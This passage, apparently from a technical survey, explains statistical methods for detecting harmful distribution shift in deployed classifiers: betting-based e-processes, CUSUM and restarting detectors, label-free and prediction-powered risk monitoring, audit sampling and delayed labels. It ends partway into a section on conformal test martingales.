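The betting method can also test the certificate directly, without calculating a confidence bound. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on each labelled request that the system misses more often than the allowance permits. Let M_t be 1 if labelled request t is a miss and 0 otherwise, and let λ_t be the size of the bet. The gambler's wealth after that request is

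E_t = E_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(M_t − u)), with E_0 = 1.

The gambler can choose λ_t using all earlier labels, but not the label they are betting on. The bet has to be between 0 and 1/u (about 8.4 in the example) so that wealth never becomes negative. The gambler bets zero on requests that the clerk doesn't label. Dubey and Huo note that this is valid as long as the operator decides which requests to leave unlabelled before seeing how they turn out.

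Suppose the gambler always bets 0.77, which is the best choice if the true miss rate is 0.20. A miss multiplies wealth by 1 + 0.77 × 0.881, or 1.68. A covered request multiplies it by 1 − 0.77 × 0.119, or 0.908. If the first five labelled requests are covered, covered, missed, covered and missed, wealth changes as follows:

| Labelled request | Outcome | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Covered | 0.91 |
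| 2 | Covered | 0.82 |
| 3 | Missed | 1.38 |
| 4 | Covered | 1.26 |
| 5 | Missed | 2.11 |

A day with 10 misses in 50 labels multiplies wealth by 3.8, and a day with 5 misses multiplies it by 0.17. If every day has 10 misses, wealth is 14 after two days and passes 40 during the third.

Large wealth is evidence against the certificate because no betting strategy can make wealth grow on average if the miss rate is at most u. In that case, the expected value of M_t − u is at most zero, so the expected value of each multiplier is at most 1. A nonnegative process that starts at one and can't grow in expectation under the null hypothesis is called a test supermartingale, which is one kind of e-process.

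Ville's inequality gives the threshold for an alarm. It bounds the probability that such a process ever reaches 1/δ_e:

P(E_t ≥ 1/δ_e for some t) ≤ δ_e.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops at label n, or earlier if wealth reaches 1/δ_e. Expected wealth when they stop is at most 1, because no stopping rule can make a series of unprofitable bets profitable. If wealth reaches 1/δ_e, they stop with at least that much, so the probability of reaching it by label n, multiplied by 1/δ_e, is at most 1. This holds for every n, and therefore also over an unlimited period.

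With δ_e = 0.025, the monitor raises an alarm when wealth reaches 40. Adding δ_e to the 2.5% chance that the allowance was wrong from the start gives a total false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however long the system runs. This limit holds even if the operator checks the wealth after every label.

The betting test is closely related to the procedure with two bounds. For any miss rate m, the gambler can run a separate series of bets against the claim that the true rate is at most m. The lower confidence bound is the smallest m for which the wealth from those bets has not reached 40. If the bound is above the allowance, the gambler's wealth from betting against the claim that the true rate is within the allowance has already reached 40.

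Dubey and Huo tested a betting monitor by replaying a language model's scores on multiple-choice questions, with a total budget of 5%. The monitor raised an alarm within 5,000 questions in all 210 runs where an independent audit had rated the shift harmful, and in none of the 222 runs with a benign shift or no shift. The separation is impressive, but the limit of 5,000 questions is generous, since the clerk would need 100 days to label that many requests. Dubey and Huo also let one wealth process continue across several certificates, which is useful when the operator updates the system repeatedly.

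### Testing every step

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the betting test for the per-step null hypothesis that the expected loss at every step, given everything observed before it, is at most the limit. Cases don't have to be independent, and the distribution can change in any way and any number of times.

This can catch failures that a test of the running average misses, because a system can fail for a while without its average since launch passing the limit. In the earlier example, the average was 11.3% a month after the miss rate had doubled. An alarm that day would have correctly signalled that the certificate no longer held, even though the average had not passed the limit.

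The two hypotheses also need different tests. A gambler who bet nothing during the good period and heavily during the bad one could reach a wealth of 40 while the running average was still within the limit. When the risk is drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore use the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound for the running average instead of betting bounds. This bound is a confidence sequence that remains valid for the average of a changing risk. In one simulation, they made a harmful class more common after every 200 cases, and this bound consistently led to an alarm.

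Unless it is one of the permitted false alarms, a per-step alarm means that the expected loss exceeded the limit at some point, but not necessarily that it is still too high. The test may also miss a brief violation, because it needs enough misses to raise an alarm. Timans and colleagues prove that the test is certain to raise an alarm eventually if the risk stays above the limit from some point onwards.

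The per-step condition is also hard to meet when misses come in clusters. Suppose a power cut generates many similar requests on one day. Once the first is found to be a miss, each of the others may have a much higher than 11.9% chance of being missed, even though the day's expected miss rate, judged the evening before, was acceptable. An operator who doesn't want to count this as a failure can instead make one bet a day on the average loss of the 50 labels. That bet is fair as long as the day's expected average is within the allowance, however closely the requests are related, but it detects a real increase more slowly. If the miss rate rises to 0.20 and the labels are independent, daily bets would take about eight days at best to reach wealth of 40, compared with about three days for separate bets.

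Timans and colleagues report a related drawback of combining labels. In a test where every new case suddenly became an outlier, the average delay fell from 91 steps with one case per step to 23 steps with 50. But those 23 steps took 1,150 cases instead of 91. They point out that a shorter delay in steps doesn't necessarily mean fewer labels.

Their main experiments compare the betting monitor with other rules, the simplest of which raises an alarm whenever the observed average loss exceeds the risk limit. They monitored many possible thresholds at once, each with its own wealth process, a risk limit of 10% and a false-alarm budget of 10%. The delays below are averages over these thresholds.

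In one experiment, a classifier trained on photographs had to recognise images of house numbers as outliers. The share of outliers rose by five percentage points every 200 steps. With all past labels, the mean delay was 408 steps for the simple average and 563 for the betting monitor. The simple average exceeded its false-alarm budget for 4% of thresholds, and the betting monitor for none. With labels from only the last 50 steps, the simple average's delay fell to 77 steps, but it exceeded its budget for 71% of thresholds. The betting monitor's delay fell to 349 steps, with no false alarms in 50 trials.

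The results were similar on satellite images, where the shift occurred naturally. The classifier learned to identify land use from images taken between 2002 and 2012, and the test used images from the following five years. The simple average had a mean delay of 166 steps, the betting monitor 262, and two other monitors with false-alarm control 324 and 340. The delays varied widely, with standard deviations often larger than the means, so the exact figures would not apply to another system.

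The simple average in these comparisons has no confidence bound, so its false alarms are evidence against reacting to raw averages, not against Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure. The betting monitor's false-alarm guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so an operator who used the results to switch to whichever threshold still looked safe would need a further correction.

### How long detection takes

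Detection delay is the number of labelled cases, or the time, between a harmful shift and the alarm. For the betting monitor, the operator can calculate an ideal delay in advance. Suppose the miss rate changes from within the allowance to a higher value p, and the gambler knows p. The best bet is then (p − u)/(u(1 − u)), which multiplies wealth by p/u after each miss and by (1 − p)/(1 − u) after each covered request. The logarithm of wealth grows on average by

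KL(p, u) = p ln(p/u) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − u))

per label. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data with miss rate p become evidence against a miss rate of u. The alarm comes when the logarithm of wealth reaches ln(1/δ_e), so the number of labels needed is about ln(1/δ_e)/KL(p, u). With δ_e = 0.025, the numerator is 3.69.

| Miss rate after the shift | Ideal delay in labels | Days at 50 labels a day |
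|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 140 | 3 |
| 0.16 | 510 | 10 |
| 0.14 | 1,900 | 38 |
| 0.13 | 6,800 | 136 |

The delay depends mostly on how far the miss rate exceeds the allowance. Halving a small excess makes the delay about four times as long. A monitor with 50 labels a day can therefore detect a doubling of the miss rate within days, but may need months to detect a rise to just above the allowance. Making the false-alarm budget ten times smaller has much less effect. It adds 2.3 to the numerator, so the delay at a miss rate of 0.20 would grow from 140 labels to about 225.

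Adding a tolerance to the limit delays detection because the miss rate then exceeds the limit by less. If the operator tests against a limit of 0.15 instead of 0.119, detecting a miss rate of 0.20 takes about 410 labels instead of 140.

These figures are averages for a gambler who knows the new miss rate and starts betting at the moment of the shift. Even then, the delay at a miss rate of 0.20 has a standard deviation of about 110 labels, so an alarm after five days instead of three would not be unusual.

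A real gambler doesn't know the new miss rate, and a bet that is ideal for one shift can be bad for another. With a constant bet of 0.77, wealth tends to grow only if the miss rate is above about 0.157. At 0.16, the delay would be about 1,900 labels instead of 510. At 0.13, each bet would still have a small expected profit, but it would come from rare runs with many misses. Wealth would usually shrink, and an alarm might never come. With a smaller bet designed for 0.13, detecting a rise to 0.20 would take about 490 labels.

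One solution is to split the initial unit of money equally between the two bets and add up their wealth. The total is still a valid test, because neither bet can make an expected profit while the certificate holds. Each bet starts with half a unit, so the successful one has to double its money once more. This increases the delay at 0.20 only slightly, from 140 labels to at most about 165.

Another solution is to adjust the bet as labels arrive. Timans and colleagues use a formula from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas that sets the bet to zero while the average loss is below the limit and increases it as the average rises further above the limit. The bet is also larger when the losses vary less.

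The largest difference between real and ideal delays often comes from the period before the shift. Suppose the gambler bets 0.77 every time while the miss rate is 10%. After ten days, wealth has typically fallen to about 0.00000003. If the miss rate then rises to 20%, the gambler has to recover these losses before reaching 40, which takes about 800 labels instead of the 140 it would take without them. If the shift comes after 40 days instead of ten, the delay is about 2,800 labels, or 55 days. Each label from the valid period adds about 1.3 labels to the later delay.

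Timans and colleagues derive a similar result in general form. For a sudden shift at time T and a constant bet λ, their approximate worst-case delay is proportional to

(ln(1/δ) + T)/(λμ),

where μ is the amount by which the new risk exceeds the limit. A good record makes the monitor slower because it counts as evidence for the certificate, and the monitor has no way to know in advance that this evidence will become irrelevant.

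Their adaptive formula avoids the gradual loss of wealth by not betting during a good period, but a long record still delays its first bet. After 2,000 labels with a 10% miss rate, the overall average passes the allowance only after another 475 labels at 20%. Basing the bet on recent labels helps. On data from a ship's gas turbine that slowly deteriorated, the mean delay fell from 1,416 steps using all labels to 394 using the last 50, then rose to 416 using only the last 10, because 10 labels are too few for a stable estimate.

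The operator can use any window to choose the bet without weakening the guarantee, because Ville's inequality holds for any bet made in advance. But if the operator removes old gains and losses from the wealth, the monitor keeps restarting, and the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is no longer limited to δ_e.

Gradual drift delays detection further because the first violations are small. The betting monitor took an average of 563 steps to detect the change when outliers became more common in stages, compared with 91 when they appeared all at once.

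### Monitors that restart

Change-point detectors accept occasional false alarms in order to detect late shifts sooner. They are designed for a process that works properly for an unknown period and then changes. A detector can start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any test does, as Podkopaev and Ramdas explain. One of these tests always starts right at the shift, so earlier cases have not weakened its evidence, however long the good period lasted.

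In betting terms, a new gambler arrives with one unit of money before each label. While the certificate holds, the gamblers' expected combined wealth is at most the money they brought, one unit per label. A false alarm requires one of them to have 1/δ units, so the expected number of labels before a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least 1/δ. Gary Lorden proved the corresponding result for restarted tests in 1971.

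To guarantee an average of a year between false alarms at 50 labels a day, the operator has to raise the alarm level from 40 to 50 × 365, or 18,250. The old level guarantees an average of only 40 labels between false alarms, which is less than a day's worth.

With a constant bet, the operator doesn't need to keep track of every gambler. The wealth of the richest one follows the rule

W_t = max(W_{t−1}, 1) × (1 + λ(M_t − u)).

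Whenever wealth falls below 1, the monitor resets it to 1. This is a form of CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), a test that E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The name comes from the usual version, which adds up logarithms and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative.

If the miss rate rises to 0.20, the restarting monitor takes about 370 labels, or just over seven days, to reach its alarm level of 18,250. The monitor that never restarts ideally takes three days, because its alarm level is much lower. But the restarting monitor's delay is about the same whether the shift comes after a week or after a year. With a constant bet of 0.77, the restarting monitor is faster on average once the certificate has been valid for about four days. If the certificate has been valid for 40 days, the restarting monitor takes about a week, while the other takes 55 days.

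The drawback is that this monitor does not limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. If false alarms came at a constant rate of one a year, the chance of at least one would be 63% in the first year and 95% within three years. They should be rarer than this if the miss rate is well below the allowance, since 18,250 labels is only the guaranteed minimum for the average run length. But an operator who has promised at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm can't keep that promise with this monitor.

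*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) shows the same trade-off with confidence sequences. Its first detector calculates a confidence sequence from the beginning of the data and raises an alarm when two of the intervals don't overlap. If the true value never changes, all the intervals contain it with probability at least 1 − α, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. But the intervals combine old and new data, so when the period before a change is long, the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of that period's length.

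Their second detector adds a backward confidence sequence, which runs from the newest case to the oldest. After a shift, its intervals settle around the new value while the forward intervals still reflect the old one. The detector raises an alarm when the two sequences no longer overlap. The average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. When the original value is known, the bound on the expected delay doesn't depend on when the shift happened. The operator in the example would need an α of about 0.000027 to guarantee an average of one year between false alarms.

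The operator can also monitor for harmful shifts alone by comparing an upper bound from the forward sequence with a lower bound from the backward one, so that improvements don't raise an alarm. In simulations covering several types of change, including a harmful shift for a simple classifier, the delay grew with the inverse square of the size of the change, as in the table above. This pattern extends beyond this method. Lorden showed that when α is small, no detector with a given average run length can have a worst-case delay much below ln(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, even if it knows both distributions.

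The backward sequence can also help to establish when a shift began, which is useful because the alarm comes later. Farran criticises existing methods for confusing the two times. Shekhar and Ramdas estimate the start of the shift as the point where the forward and backward intervals are furthest apart. In one simulated run, the mean of a series rose from 0 to 0.4 after 800 observations, and the alarm came at observation 1,264. Their estimates of the start were accurate in several simulations but have no theoretical guarantee.

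Restarts are also useful for quantities other than the miss rate. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses them to monitor whether a deployed risk model's predicted odds rise too steeply or too gradually compared with actual outcomes.

Which kind of monitor to use depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm shuts down the service or ends a contract, one false alarm a year may be unacceptable, and a monitor that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm is worth the extra delay in detection. If an alarm only leads the clerk to label a few hundred more requests, a restarting monitor is usually better. An operator can also run both on the same labels, using the restarting monitor to decide when to investigate and the other to decide when to declare that the certificate has failed.

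## Monitoring the risk when labels are few, late or missing

A clerk has to spend time producing labels, and some outcomes, such as whether a borrower repays a loan, aren't known for months. Unlabelled requests and the model's scores for them are much more plentiful. Several methods use these data to replace or supplement labels, but without further assumptions they can't establish whether the system still works.

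### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Suppose 12% of requests are about refunds, and the classifier's sets for them always include billing and never delivery. While billing handles refunds, the sets cover all of these requests, and the system's overall miss rate is 10%. If the company then moves refunds to delivery, the sets miss all of them and the overall miss rate rises to 22%, even though the requests and the classifier's scores and sets stay the same.

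A monitor without labels receives identical data in both worlds, so it is equally likely to raise an alarm in each. If the operator has limited the false-alarm probability to 5%, the monitor has at most a 5% chance of detecting the failure. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a proof of this kind for prediction sets and extends it to randomized rules. More unlabelled data don't help, because they only describe more precisely what the two worlds have in common.

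*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a test of this limit in two domains. When only the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, every label-free measure stayed exactly the same, which was inevitable because those measures don't depend on the outcomes.

A label-free monitor therefore needs an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds, and the right assumption depends on the kind of shift. Suppose half of the calibration requests mentioning a charger were about broken products, and requests mentioning a charger then become twice as common. Under covariate shift, half of them are still about broken products, but under label shift, the increase may be due to more products breaking, which would raise the share above half. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that a method that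 estimates the error rate correctly under one of these assumptions gets it wrong under the other.

### Predicting which outputs are wrong

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with a second model, called an error estimator, which predicts from each input how wrong the main model's output will be. Their procedure adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's comparison of two confidence bounds:

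1. Train the error estimator on labelled cases.
2. On other labelled cases, choose a cutoff and flag every case whose predicted error is above it. The cutoff should catch as many high-error cases as possible while keeping false flags below a set share of all flags, such as 20%.
3. After deployment, track the share of cases that the estimator flags.
4. Subtract the share of false flags at calibration and a margin for sampling error. This gives an anytime-valid lower bound on the share of high-error cases.
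5. Raise an alarm when this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original share of high-error cases, plus a tolerance.

For the request classifier, a high-error case is a miss. Step 4 uses the fact that

P(miss) ≥ P(flagged and missed) = P(flagged) − P(flagged but covered).

Nobody can measure the last term without labels, so Amoukou and colleagues use its value from calibration instead. They have to assume that the share of false flags, averaged over all cases since launch, never exceeds that value.

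Suppose that 1,000 labelled requests include 100 misses, and that the estimator flags 64 of these and 16 covered requests. It therefore flags 8% of all requests, and false flags make up 1.6% of all requests. If it later flags 20% of requests, the miss rate must be at least 18.4%, ignoring sampling error. But if the company launches a phone app, and the estimator flags many short requests that the classifier handles well, the same calculation leads to a false alarm. The assumption rules this out, but it doesn't prevent the monitor from missing failures. If the company moves refunds to delivery, for example, the share of flagged requests stays the same and the monitor raises no alarm.

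In their experiments, Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, the share of false flags was often less than one percentage point too high, which they consider negligible next to their false-alarm budget of 20%. But these percentages measure different things. The extra false flags are an error in the estimated risk that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. If the true risk is right at the limit, even a small error will eventually cause a false alarm. Operators can allow for it by adding a percentage point or two to the tolerance, but they need labels to check whether that is enough.

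The researchers also propose a more sensitive test, which compares the current rate of flagged misses with the rate at calibration. In the example, the 18.4% would need to exceed 6.4% instead of 10% to raise an alarm. But the test can also raise an alarm when the overall miss rate hasn't changed. If misses stay at 10% of requests but the estimator starts to flag nearly all of them, flagged misses rise from 6.4% to almost 10% of requests.

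Their main results use this more sensitive test. In one experiment, they trained models on four tabular datasets after removing most of the data from certain groups, then gradually brought those groups back. The error estimators were poor, explaining only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors. Even so, the monitor detected 83% of the shifts that the same test rated as harmful when given the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. When they put the predicted errors directly into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, the corresponding figures were 67% and 41%.

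Natural shifts were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate model for each US state to predict from 2014 census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and applied each model to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 cases after they began, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. An alarm from this monitor is therefore good evidence of harm, but the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that there is none. The less sensitive test had fewer false alarms but detected far fewer shifts, and none in a dataset of California house prices.

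### Monitoring a model that adapts during use

Test-time adaptation continually updates a model's parameters using the unlabelled inputs it receives. This can keep the model accurate for longer after a shift, but it can also ruin the model. An error estimator trained on the original model may no longer suit the adapted one.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, instead use the model's own uncertainty, defined as one minus the highest probability it gives to any answer. They choose a cutoff that separates right answers from wrong ones on labelled calibration cases, and flag new cases whose uncertainty is above it. After each adaptation, they run the current model on the same calibration cases and choose a new cutoff, because adaptation can change the scale of the probabilities. TENT, a popular adaptation method, deliberately makes the model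 more confident, for example.

The rest of the procedure is similar to that of Amoukou and colleagues, but it needs a weaker assumption. For ordinary classification errors,

error rate = P(flagged) − P(flagged but right) + P(not flagged but wrong).

Subtracting the original share of false flags from the current share of flags therefore gives a valid lower bound as long as the share of false flags has not risen by more than the current share of unflagged errors. In the earlier example, the estimator failed to flag errors on 3.6% of requests. If that share stayed the same, false flags could rise from 1.6% to 5.2% of requests before the bound became invalid.

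Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor on several adaptation methods, with a tolerance of five percentage points and a false-alarm budget of 20%. When they added strong noise to photographs, it raised an alarm for every method in fewer than 25 batches of images. It raised no alarms on clean photographs or on satellite images, where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. In another test, they made TENT adapt so aggressively that the model gave the same answer for every image, and the monitor detected this soon after.

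The assumption held in most of these tests, but it failed throughout the strong-noise test for a model that did not adapt. The cutoff never changes for such a model, which makes the assumption harder to satisfy. The request classifier is also fixed, so its operator can't rely on the good results for adaptive models. Uncertainty also worked poorly for methods that adapt only a model's last layer. For those methods, the distance between an input and the nearest category's typical features was a better signal. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels from the new data.

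### Correcting synthetic labels with true ones

A few true labels can remove the need for such assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Guangyi Zhang and colleagues, uses another model to predict the outcomes of unlabelled cases. These predictions, called synthetic labels, may be systematically wrong, so the method uses cases with true labels to estimate the resulting error in the risk estimate and subtract it.

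Let L be the true loss on a case and L̃ the loss calculated from its synthetic label. Then

E[L] = E[L̃] + E[L − L̃].

The monitor can estimate the first term on the right from a large number of unlabelled cases. The second term is the correction, which requires both kinds of label but only a few cases. The full estimate also includes a weight η, which controls how much the synthetic labels count:

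risk estimate = η × (average L̃ on unlabelled cases) + (average L on labelled cases) − η × (average L̃ on labelled cases).

If the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, the two terms with η cancel on average, so the expected value of the estimate is the true risk, however bad the synthetic labels are. The weight can change over time, but it has to be set before the current data are used. Otherwise, it could be set to whichever value gave the most alarming result.

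Suppose a language model assigns a category to each of the day's 500 requests, 50 of which the clerk has labelled. The returned set omits the language model's category for 63 of the 450 unlabelled requests, or 14%. Among the 50 labelled requests, 8 sets omit the language model's category and 6 omit the true category.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Synthetic miss rate, unlabelled requests | 14% |
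| True miss rate, labelled requests | 12% |
| Synthetic miss rate, labelled requests | 16% |
| Estimate with η = 1 | 14 + 12 − 16 = 10% |
| Estimate with η = 0.5 | 7 + 12 − 8 = 11% |
| Estimate with η = 0 | 12% |

With η = 0, the estimate uses only the clerk's labels. With η = 1, the estimate is two points lower because the clerk happened to draw requests with more synthetic misses than the rest.

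The method also works when refunds have moved to delivery. If the language model still assigns refunds to billing, the synthetic miss rate stays the same, but the true miss rate among the labelled requests rises, and so does the estimate. Detection here depends entirely on the clerk's labels.

The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between true and synthetic losses. With n labelled and N unlabelled cases and the best possible η, the variance of the estimate is the variance from labels alone multiplied by

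1 − ρ² × N/(n + N).

With 50 labelled and 450 unlabelled requests, the estimate is as precise as one from the following number of true labels:

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of true labels |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 65 |
| 0.8 | 118 |
| 0.9 | 185 |

A bad choice of η can make the estimate worse than one based on labels alone. If true and synthetic misses are equally common and have a correlation of 0.3, setting η = 1 increases the variance by about half. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the best η from recent data.

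Detection improves by less than one would expect from the table, because the corrected estimate for a single step can range from −η to 1 + η, and a larger range widens the confidence bound. Suppose the miss rate rises to 0.20 on the first day, the limit is the allowance of 0.119, and the monitor takes one labelled request and nine unlabelled ones at each step. With an error budget of 2.5%, the paper's approximate formula gives a delay of about 240 labels without synthetic labels and about 210 with synthetic labels at a correlation of 0.8, although the variance has fallen by more than half. Even this gain disappears if the monitor has to allow for values of η as high as 1, so the operator should set the highest permitted η in advance and keep it no larger than necessary.

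The method has the same false-alarm guarantee as Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure. It also tests the average risk since launch, so it is slow to detect a failure after a long period of low risk.

### Experiments with image classifiers and language models

Zhang and colleagues used one labelled case and 15 unlabelled cases at each step in their main experiments, usually with a false-alarm budget of 25%. In one experiment, they gradually added noise to small photographs and used a larger network to produce the synthetic labels. The average risk passed the limit at step 600. Prediction-powered monitoring raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels did so at about step 800, so synthetic labels reduced the delay from about 200 true labels to about 160. Schirmer and colleagues' method, which used only unlabelled images, raised no alarm.

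The synthetic labels don't have to come from a separate model. In a version of the experiment that measured squared loss, they were the deployed classifier's own predictions, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 790.

In the other main experiment, a small language model answered questions from several standard tests, and other language models supplied the synthetic labels. From step 200, the questions became too hard for the small model. Its average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without them. Stronger labelling models gave earlier alarms:

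| Model supplying synthetic labels | Alarm with η fixed at 1 | Alarm with adaptive η |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With GPT-4.1, the delay after the violation was 170 steps, about a third shorter than without synthetic labels. In trials without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target throughout.

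These gains are modest, and the false-alarm budgets are large, so an operator with a 5% budget should expect longer delays. The operator also needs some true labels at every step. If labels arrive only at every tenth step, Zhang and colleagues use the unsupervised bound of Schirmer and colleagues for the steps in between, which again requires that bound's assumption about false flags.

### Drawing the audit sample

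The correction works only if the labelled requests are representative of the others, as the clerk's random sample is. The first 50 requests of the morning might not be representative, because people who write overnight may have different problems from those who write in the afternoon.

Complaints are a particularly misleading sample. Suppose the system misses 50 of 500 requests, a true miss rate of 10%. If 40% of the affected customers complain, and 2% of the others complain about something else, there are 29 complaints, of which 20 involve a miss. The miss rate among complaints is therefore 69%. If the clerk labelled only the requests without complaints, the measured rate would be 6.4%.

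Sometimes a system's decisions determine which outcomes become known. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, give the example of lending, where a bank learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them. The bank can't tell from the repayment records of accepted applicants how many of the rejected ones would have repaid.

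An operator can still label some kinds of request more often than others if they choose the selection probabilities in advance and correct for them. If request i is selected with probability πᵢ and turns out to be a miss, it counts as 1/πᵢ misses. The expected contribution of a missed request is then πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1, the same as if the clerk labelled everything.

Suppose staff escalate 100 of the 500 requests because they look difficult. The system misses 30 of these and 20 of the other 400, so the true miss rate is 10%. The clerk labels 25 randomly chosen requests from each group and finds, on average, 7.5 misses among the escalated requests and 1.25 among the others. The raw miss rate is 17.5%, which is too high because escalated requests make up half the labeled sample but only a fifth of all requests. The selection probabilities were 1/4 for escalated requests and 1/16 for the others. Weighting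 each miss by the inverse of its selection probability gives 7.5 × 4 + 1.25 × 16 = 50 misses, so the estimated miss rate is 10%.

The betting monitor can use the same weights. Let Sₜ be 1 if the clerk labels request t and 0 otherwise. Wealth then follows

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(Sₜ/πₜ)(Mₜ − u)).

Since Sₜ/πₜ has an expected value of 1 whether or not the request is a miss, the bet still has no expected profit while the certificate holds. To keep wealth from going negative, the bet must be at most the smallest selection probability divided by u. Very small probabilities therefore limit the gambler to small bets. They also make the estimate noisy, because a single miss can count as many misses.

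The clerk can label every complaint and a random tenth of the remaining requests, giving each complaint a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of 10. Weights can't make complaints alone a valid sample, because the operator doesn't know how likely each customer was to complain. They also can't correct for requests that have no chance of selection.

Missing labels can reintroduce the problem even after a random draw. Suppose the clerk finds 5 misses among 50 selected requests but can't establish the true category of 4 others. The sample's miss rate is 10% if the system covered all four and 18% if it missed them all. Leaving the four out would understate the miss rate if unclear requests are more likely to be misses. Counting them as covered preserves the false-alarm guarantee but delays detection.

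### When labels arrive late

If every label takes exactly 14 days to arrive, the gambler can process the requests in their original order and make the same bets two weeks later. Each bet remains fair because the wait reveals nothing about the outcome. Dubey and Huo's guarantee covers late labels as long as the system's configuration stays fixed. According to *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), confidence bounds on audited losses also remain valid when labels are late, provided that the cases are chosen at random and the choice doesn't depend on labels that have yet to arrive. The bounds are wider in the meantime because fewer labels are available.

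Varying delays are also harmless if they are unrelated to the outcomes, as when the clerk is on holiday. But delays and outcomes can be related indirectly. If difficult requests take longer to label and the system misses them more often, the labels that arrive first will make the system look better than it is.

A monitor can raise false alarms when misses are confirmed sooner than covered requests. Suppose the clerk learns of misses after two days, when customers write again, but confirms covered requests only after ten days without further contact. With a miss rate of 10%, five of the 50 selected requests are misses each day. By the fourth day, the monitor has received ten misses and no covered requests. With a bet of 0.77, wealth passes 40 at the eighth miss, so the monitor raises an alarm even though the certificate holds.

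This distortion fades once covered requests start to arrive at their normal rate, but it can return when the volume changes. If the number of requests doubles during a sale and the clerk's sample doubles with it, the monitor soon receives 10 misses a day but still 45 covered requests from the quieter period, so the apparent miss rate is 18%.

Errors that surface late make the risk look too low at first. A hospital may confirm a correct diagnosis within days but discover an overlooked disease only months later, when the patient returns. The early labels are mostly successes, so a gambler betting that the risk is too high loses wealth on them and has to recover it from later evidence.

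*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) describes a related problem in experiments. Most anytime-valid methods assume that cases come in a fixed order, but a treatment that affects how quickly outcomes appear also affects which cases are available at any given time. The request monitor can avoid this problem with a fixed waiting period long enough for nearly all outcomes to become known, such as 30 days. The operator processes each day's selected requests together when their waiting period ends, and holds any misses that surface earlier until then. To preserve the false-alarm guarantee, the operator counts requests that are still unresolved as covered.

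The wait for labels adds to the detection delay. If the miss rate rises to 0.20, the ideal delay is three days with immediate labels and 17 days if labels take two weeks. At 100 misses a day, that is about 1,700 misses before the alarm instead of 300. When the wait is long, getting labels sooner shortens the delay more than collecting more of them. Getting them a week sooner would save seven days here, while doubling the clerk's sample to 100 requests a day would save only about a day and a half.

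Prati and de Faria propose an interim estimate. Until a case's label arrives, they count the case using the model's probabilities for each category, then replace these with the true category. The estimate's bias depends on how accurate those probabilities are. In their experiments, the method recovered the correct recall (the share of a category's cases that the model identifies) on some real datasets, but only partly corrected other measures. The method also can't detect the refund change before labels arrive, because the model would remain just as confident that refunds belong to billing.

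## Testing for any change in the data

The monitors in the last two sections estimate the risk from labels or proxies for them. An operator can instead test the certificate's assumption that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases. Such a test may detect a change before it affects the miss rate, and some versions need no labels. But it may also raise an alarm about a harmless change.

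### From ranks to evidence

A conformal test martingale is a betting test of exchangeability. (A martingale is a process whose expected next value equals its current value, like the wealth of a gambler in a fair game.) When the n-th case arrives, the operator ranks its score sₙ among all n scores so far:

pₙ = (number of scores below sₙ + θ × number of scores equal to sₙ)/n.

The second count includes sₙ itself, and θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the first new request's true category has a higher score than 940 of the 1,000 calibration requests, and no scores tie, the new request's conformal p-value is about 0.94.

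Under exchangeability, the newest score is equally likely to take any of the n places, so the p-value is uniform between 0 and 1. Its place also reveals nothing about the order of the earlier scores, which makes the p-values independent of each other. If a shift makes the true categories fit worse, their scores rise and the p-values bunch up near 1. A gambler can profit from this by multiplying their wealth after each case by

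f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5).

An ε of 1 is a bet on high ranks, −1 is a bet on low ranks, and 0 is no bet. The average multiplier is 1 when the p-value is uniform, so the gambler can't expect a profit while exchangeability holds. Ville's inequality then applies as it did to bets on misses, and raising an alarm when wealth reaches 100 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 1%.

### The Simple Jumper

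The gambler doesn't know in advance whether ranks will rise or fall. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, use a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which bets on both:

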